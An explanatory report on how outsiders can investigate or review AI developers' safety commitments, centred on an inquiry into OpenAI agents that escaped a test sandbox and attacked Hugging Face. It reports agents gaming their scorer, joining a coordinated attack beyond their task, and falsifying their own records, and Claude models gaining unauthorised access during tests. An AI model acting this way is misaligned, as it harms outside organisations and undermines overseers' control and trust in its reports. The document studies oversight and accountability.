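# External inquiry and complaint mechanisms for AI developers' commitments

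## What does accepting outside inquiry or complaints mean?

External inquiry and complaint mechanisms let a person or body outside an AI company examine what the company did. A regulator may investigate an accident during testing, an auditor may check whether the company took the safety measures it announced, and a user or an author may make an allegation and expect an answer. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made many public commitments about safety. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law required them. A developer can make such commitments without agreeing to let an outsider investigate a breach or decide a complaint about one.

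When a government joins a human rights treaty, it takes on the treaty's duties, but it can choose separately whether to let an expert committee hear individuals' complaints against it or open an inquiry into its conduct. AI developers have no comparable procedure for accepting or declining outside complaints and inquiries, so readers have to check each clause of their commitments to learn what they have accepted.

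### Inquiry, complaint, evaluation, compliance review

An inquiry is an outside investigation into a particular incident or suspected breach. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) counts this among the incidents that European regulators want to prevent. An outside team that reconstructs how such an escape happened is conducting an inquiry.

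A complaint is an allegation by someone other than the developer that the developer broke a commitment or caused harm, and it calls for an answer. An author who uses OpenAI's web form *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* to allege that the company breached its copyright commitments is making a complaint, even though the form is labeled an inquiry.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A compliance review is an outside check of whether a developer kept its commitments. Anthropic, for example, has promised to commission a review of its safety policy about once a year.

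Evaluations test the model rather than oversee the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. Testing the model could not have revealed the missed deadline. Someone had to check the company's records against its policy, and in this case Anthropic did that itself.

### The main sets of commitments

The table lists the four sets of commitments that matter most here, with the signatories of each. Each company writes its own safety framework, so for those the table lists the companies that had published one.

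| Commitments | Companies |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–2024 (16) | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024–2025 (20) | 01.ai, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
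| Company safety frameworks, late 2025 (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, September 2026 (21, plus xAI for one chapter) | Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI (xAI for one chapter). Other companies: Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

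The White House commitments came first, with seven companies agreeing to them in July 2023. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, gives outsiders two main roles. The companies promised to use independent experts for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its dangerous abilities and weak points. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. Both roles concern flaws in a model. A researcher who suspects that a company skipped its red-teaming has nowhere under the text to report it, and nobody has a right to investigate.

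Within days of the commitments, *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) credited the companies with reasonably detailed statements of intent, but called for independent auditing, continuous monitoring and agreed consequences for companies that fell short. Morar and Trivedi wanted civil society groups to help design these measures, whereas the commitments gave such groups only a consulting role, at the companies' discretion.

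Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and MLex (2025) reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined them. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Each also agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

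The Seoul text is much weaker on outside scrutiny. Its heading on accountability covers only internal measures: governance frameworks, assigned roles and sufficient resources. Companies should give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish. Paragraph VIII, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing whether a company follows its framework, so a company can comply by stating that none of them are involved.

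The outside scrutiny that the Seoul signatories accept therefore depends on the frameworks they wrote for themselves. Twelve of the 20 had published one by late 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, six had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had issued documents of another kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a recurring element of the frameworks, but it groups intentions to set up internal oversight with intentions to set up external oversight, which differ greatly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

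The same index credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, staff may report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, and the company must investigate promptly. The policy has no equivalent channel for anyone else. An outside researcher with good evidence of a breach can write to the company, but the policy does not require the company to do anything in response.

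### The EU Code and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, differs from the other commitments because it is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act. The Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The Code's three chapters set out practical ways to meet those duties. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all such providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

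Signing is optional because the Code is only one way to prove compliance with the Act. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show compliance, and the European Commission will focus on whether it follows the Code. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission expects such a provider to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

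The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the Code by September 2026. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta signed none of the Code and publicly refused to do so on 18 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Act*, a law firm's review of the Code. Eleven of the 20 Seoul signatories are not on the Code's list, including Nvidia and all three Chinese developers. Absence from the list is weaker evidence than Meta's refusal, since the Act binds only providers that place a model on the EU market and the Commission adds names as it confirms signatures.

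The Code's Copyright chapter requires a channel for rights holders' complaints, and its Safety and Security chapter calls for independent outside evaluators in some cases. But the Commission's power to investigate a provider comes from the Act and applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing the Code changes the standard the Commission applies first.

### Four questions to put to any procedure

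Words like "audit" and "independent review" cover arrangements with little in common. Four questions separate them:

1. Who can start the procedure?
2. Who decides?
3. What may they see?
4. What follows from a finding?

If only the developer can start a procedure, it can avoid awkward subjects. It also matters whether reviewers can reach their own conclusions or only advise management. Access limits what investigators can find, and those who see only published documents can check only what the developer chose to publish. Investigators may also be restricted in what they can tell the public. Many developers will want a redaction right, the power to remove material from an outsider's report before publication, and readers then need some way of knowing whether the removed material was important. A successful complaint may lead to a remedy for the complainant, such as a correction, a changed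 policy or compensation. It may also lead to a penalty, or to no consequence at all.

Anthropic's compliance review looks weak when judged by these questions. Anthropic initiates the review itself, commissioning a third party about once a year to assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from the review, so a reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time without judging whether its reasoning was sound. The policy does not specify which records the reviewer may inspect, and it does not require anyone to publish the result or act on it.

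The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* describes how a company that has built a product on another firm's model can complain under Article 89 of the AI Act. The model's provider cannot prevent the complaint. The Commission assesses the allegation, and its AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The weak point is who can complain. Help Net Security explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool, which is open to individuals, excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a member of the public who thinks that a developer has neglected systemic risk cannot use either route.

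### Consent, and procedures that need none

Anthropic's review and the Article 89 complaint also differ in where their authority comes from. A developer agrees to an accepted procedure, whereas an imposed one applies by law. The AI Office's powers over model providers are imposed. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and later that month the Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that answers such a request is obeying the law, so its answer should not be recorded as voluntarily accepting scrutiny.

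Accepted procedures also differ in how far the consent extends. One-off consent is agreement to a single inquiry or review, negotiated for that occasion. For example, early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is valuable, and more than most outsiders obtain, but joining a pilot does not commit a company to joining the next one.

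Standing consent is agreement given in advance to every case of a defined kind. It matters most after an embarrassing failure, when a company has strong reasons to refuse an inquiry or to bargain over access until the findings can't hurt it. Standing consent removes that choice, at least on paper. It can be opt-in, where a procedure applies only to those who accept it, or opt-out, where it applies unless they refuse. Anthropic's promise of a yearly compliance review is a weak form of opt-in standing consent, because the company still has to hire the reviewer each time.

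A developer can also change or withdraw its standing consent. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, and its Board can approve another without asking any outsider. A signatory of the EU Code may withdraw at any time, though its duties under the Act would remain.

### Why boards and trusts do not count as external

Developers also have their own bodies to oversee management. At Anthropic these are the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees who have a role in the company's governance. Both receive the company's risk reports, and the Board hears every quarter about alleged breaches of the policy. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

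Neither the Board nor the trust counts as an external mechanism here, and nor do internal safety committees. The policy gives outsiders no right to bring a case before the Board or the trust, and both rely heavily on the company for information about events. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Board also approves changes to the policy, so if it ruled on a breach, it would be interpreting a rule that it can rewrite.

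The label "external" describes a body's position relative to the company, not how rigorous it is. An independent-minded trustee could be stricter with management than a consultant who hopes for another contract. When the trust asks an outside expert for a review, the expert's work is external, but the trust's request is still part of the company's own governance.

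## What happened when developers let outsiders investigate an incident?

The clearest example of an outside inquiry at an AI developer took place at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI consented to this inquiry only and agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish an outline of the scope and terms, so outsiders can judge the procedure as well as the findings.

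### The inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI took at least a week after the agents first misbehaved to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved. The two organisations reached an agreement on 29 July, and three investigators began work on OpenAI's premises that evening. Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, were METR staff. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research and was working under contract to METR.

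Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

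OpenAI confined the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It chose the first date because, by its account, a model had then gained administrator rights on one of its internal systems for the first time, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The transcripts supported the second date. Checking the first was out of scope. Within that period, the investigators could address seven questions:

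1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company, only under test, or never intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

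METR had included close equivalents of the first six questions in a proposal published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh is reasonable, since an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs have no solution of the intended kind. Answering it also shifts some attention from OpenAI's model to the test.

The inquiry's scope excluded much of what an outsider would want to know about OpenAI itself. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for fixing the problems. They could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other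 circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Because the inquiry was limited to what the agents did, the investigators could not examine whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

### How two days became six

The agreement gave the investigators two days on site. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied some 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the board's full 1.2 million entries, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

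On 3 August Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap clearly, and OpenAI accepted because assembling everything would have taken much longer. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they tested the evidence itself. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that its selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

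The investigators made a second detailed request, and OpenAI agreed to most of it. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search whose terms the investigators knew. These overlapped with the earlier selection, and together the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their sampling test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They first learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, always in small and obvious tests, and could not rule out subtler cases.

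If the inquiry had stopped after the two planned days, it would have relied on a selection containing less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators could have warned readers that some activity was missing, but they would not have known how much. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the check and acting on the result, but it was not required to do either. An investigator with a right to the data would not have had to depend on a second and third invitation.

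The investigators also depended on OpenAI's models to get through the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR took no fee for the inquiry, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

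Wijk and colleagues acknowledge problems with the AI agents they used for analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data while preparing one early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that the conduct it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. They judged that nobody could have done a similar inquiry in the same time without AI help. That is probably right, so future investigators will face the same problem, though a model from another developer would at least have had no part in the events.

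### Control over the published report

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the outline of scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model, and some technical details and counts.

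The investigators had two protections when OpenAI removed material from their report. They worked with OpenAI on wording to show readers where it had done so, and they opened the report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing and whether the investigators thought it mattered, but not what it was.

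OpenAI also commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own post-mortem. The post-mortem drew on their findings, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers lead inquiries into serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, and look for the causes of the behaviour as well as its extent. The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder reported it, with what OpenAI allowed.

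| | METR's proposal, July 2026 | The inquiry at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model that made up about 95% of the agents; access to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; no direct access to OpenAI's stored data |
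| Staff interviews | Yes | Yes, with nine researchers |
| Training data | Automated searches, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred in training | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Planned fixes | Judge whether they would reliably address the causes | Out of scope |
| Potential for worse | Ask whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances | Out of scope |
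| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

METR had accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI was that kind of inquiry. It came fairly close to the proposal on transcripts and interviews but left out almost everything about causes. METR also wanted the most thorough inquiries to include ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Those tests would have gone even further beyond what OpenAI allowed.

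The investigators' lack of access to the research model may be the most serious gap. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a defensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators could only read what the agents had written at the time. They could not put the model back in the same position, change one fact and see whether it acted differently.

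### Was this independent?

Critics of the inquiry mostly praised the investigators but objected to the terms. OpenAI had picked the dates, agreed on the questions, held the data and could redact whatever it chose, so these critics thought the result should not be called independent. OpenAI could also decline to invite METR again. Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it saw how much was out of scope. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, reported more general unease among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and said both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

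Wijk and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on good relations with companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This awareness "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They regard the inquiry as a strong precedent because OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was running and shared more data when they asked.

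The admission is honest but awkward, because the statement at the head of the report covers information that OpenAI removed, and no comparable statement identifies any places where the investigators themselves chose a milder word or moved an unflattering fact further down. Fear of losing access can influence investigators even when a company has no right to redact their report. Still, the findings hardly read as a whitewash, since they describe hundreds of a company's agents knowingly joining an attack on another firm.

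Access seems to matter more than money here. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. It can therefore afford to turn down developers' fees, but it cannot buy access to the transcripts.

Withdrawing might have won METR wider terms, since OpenAI had already announced the assessment and a public resignation would have embarrassed it. But it might equally have left the public with only OpenAI's own account. Later events give METR's approach some support. In October, METR published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee ran the test and found several new weaknesses. The August inquiry had not been allowed to examine safeguards. OpenAI might have agreed to the later work in any case, but a public quarrel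 was unlikely to make it easier.

In mid-October, according to NDTV, METR also proposed better terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may speak differently when a manager is listening.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the science does not yet support talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing", as she explains in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Developers do not usually make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, an outsider's overall verdict on a company deserves less trust than the evidence behind it,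 and other researchers need to see that evidence to argue with the verdict. A cap of thirty excerpts is then a more serious limitation than it would be in a field where experts broadly agree on how to read the data.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside inquiry, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Its preparations for the inquiry had led it to correct the public record before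 the inquiry reported any findings.

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. Several terms are broader than OpenAI's. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI limited the investigators to fixed dates. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with two planned days at OpenAI, and the parties can extend it by mutual consent. Anthropic could therefore let the inquiry lapse while METR still has questions, although the company says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

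An eight-week first term starting in September would end in November. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications showed no report on the four incidents. METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the company's use of AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the incident inquiry. Readers can therefore compare what the two developers promised their investigators, but results are available only for OpenAI.

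The best guide to publication rights is a broader arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

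If those terms also govern the report on the four incidents, METR will have more power than it had at OpenAI, where the investigators could indicate that important information was missing. A right to argue publicly that a particular redaction was unjustified discourages a developer from removing material to protect its image. The exclusion of model architecture could still matter if the cause of an incident lay there.

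Anthropic's reassessment of the incidents shows why access to the models is valuable. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning. For the later assessment, Anthropic re-ran the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

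The investigators at OpenAI could not run this experiment on the research model. Their account of why the agents joined the attack relies mainly on the agents' written reasoning, the same kind of evidence that had led Anthropic to a conclusion it later withdrew. Their findings about why the agents acted are therefore less firm than their findings about what the agents did. The account may still be right, and the messages the agents sent one another offer some support for it.

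### The UK institute's own test

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the circumstances differed from those of the company's own incidents because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards.

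Anthropic said in August that it was analysing the incident in depth and planning an independent review with METR. The agreement it later described covers the four incidents from its own tests but not this one. In its assessment of those four, Anthropic said it also planned to study the transcripts from the institute's test.

The institute is external to Anthropic, so what it reports about Claude counts as outside scrutiny of the model. But the incident also followed from the institute's decision to give the model internet access, and on that decision the institute is no more external than OpenAI was when it investigated itself. Anthropic has a conflict too, because its model's reputation is at stake. An investigator who had no part in the test would have neither conflict.

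### A federal investigator

The inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic both began at the company's invitation. Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry want a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and a law requiring AI companies to submit to investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The NTSB, an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, establishes the probable cause, and recommends changes. Other agencies regulate and issue fines, and the courts decide liability.

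Under that model, OpenAI would have had no say in whether an inquiry took place, which dates it covered or whether it looked at the company's safeguards. The NTSB can subpoena records and testimony. It also relies on the companies involved, and routinely makes manufacturers and operators parties to an investigation so that their engineers can help establish the facts. Those parties may propose findings, but the board's own staff carry out the final analysis and the board adopts the report. An AI investigator would need the same kind of help. The METR team, for example, needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data.

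Confidentiality would still be a constraint, but a different body would apply it, so a developer could argue for a redaction and lose. Federal law limits what the NTSB may disclose about trade secrets, but allows disclosure to protect health and safety once the board has notified the company concerned. Investigators would also have no reason to soften their wording for fear of not being asked back, a pressure that Wijk and colleagues acknowledged.

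The analogy to plane crash investigations is weakest at the start of the process, because a crash is hard to miss, while an AI incident may exist only as a few lines in a company's records. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it. A federal investigator would therefore depend on companies having a separate duty to keep records, search them and report what they find. Congress would have to decide which incidents count as serious enough, and whether those include attacks that failed or stayed inside the company's own network.

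Another difficulty is that NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, and AI developers replace their models faster than that. The board usually publishes a preliminary report of the basic facts within about a month, roughly as long as METR's team took, and an AI investigator could do the same while still working on the causes. It would also need the power to make developers preserve the model, transcripts and training data in usable form. Otherwise, it might find that the main evidence, the model, is encrypted and that nobody can run it.

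Congress has begun to hear from outside investigators. On 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the Senate written testimony about the attack on Hugging Face, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents.

Even a body with all these powers would offer little to the victim of an incident. The NTSB's recommendations do not bind the companies that receive them, and the law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Hugging Face would have gained a fuller and more authoritative account of the attack, but it would still have to go to court for compensation. California is already suing OpenAI over the same events.

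## Which regular outside reviews do developers accept?

Several developers let outsiders examine their models or their reasoning about risk without waiting for an accident or allegation. Most of this work measures how dangerous a model is, and much less of it checks whether the company kept its commitments.

### Tests before release

The most familiar outside review is a test of a new model shortly before its release. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements were voluntary and gave neither institute the power to hold back a model.

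METR does similar work. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

An evaluator's results can mislead if the developer has secretly trained the model to do badly on certain tasks, or has supplied a weaker version than its own staff use. METR therefore asks the developer to confirm in writing, in what it calls an assurance checklist, that it has done nothing of this kind. OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist lets the evaluation cover some of the company's conduct as well as the model, but it relies on the company's own answers.

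The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in tests tied to a model's release. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so such tests would not have covered it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising, at least for risks from misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

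### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic makes its case about how much danger its models pose. Reviewers examine the company's evidence and reasoning, so a review comes closer to assessing the company's conduct than a test of the model does. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | What METR reviewed | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What Anthropic changed or removed |
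|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August 2026 risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions; METR made minor changes after comments |
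| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August 2026 risk report, alongside a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in the separate study |

Anthropic produced its pilot report on sabotage risk "as practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Sabotage here means action a model takes on its own initiative that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received an unredacted draft in August 2025 and spent about two months questioning it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic too confident that Opus 4 would reveal any bad intentions in its written reasoning.

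Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what its employees believed, but had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published.

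For the March review, METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disputes how much Anthropic's tests proved, since the model may have recognised some of them as tests. The reviewers were more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. They also read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that publishing them would have added little to public understanding of the risk.

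Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends the review of the earlier version, which covers what Anthropic wrote before it saw METR's criticisms. If METR had published only a review of the revised report, readers would not have learned about two significant issues and six minor ones that Anthropic had since dealt with.

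METR's harshest criticism, in May, concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had relied mainly on their answers to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. Five employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

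METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that it was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating research.

The October review was lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began before the company announced its broader access for METR and did not benefit from it.

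METR went further in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR put it more strongly in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreting the findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that AI research at the company had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A compliance reviewer would have to settle questions like this about whether a company has crossed a threshold in its own policy.

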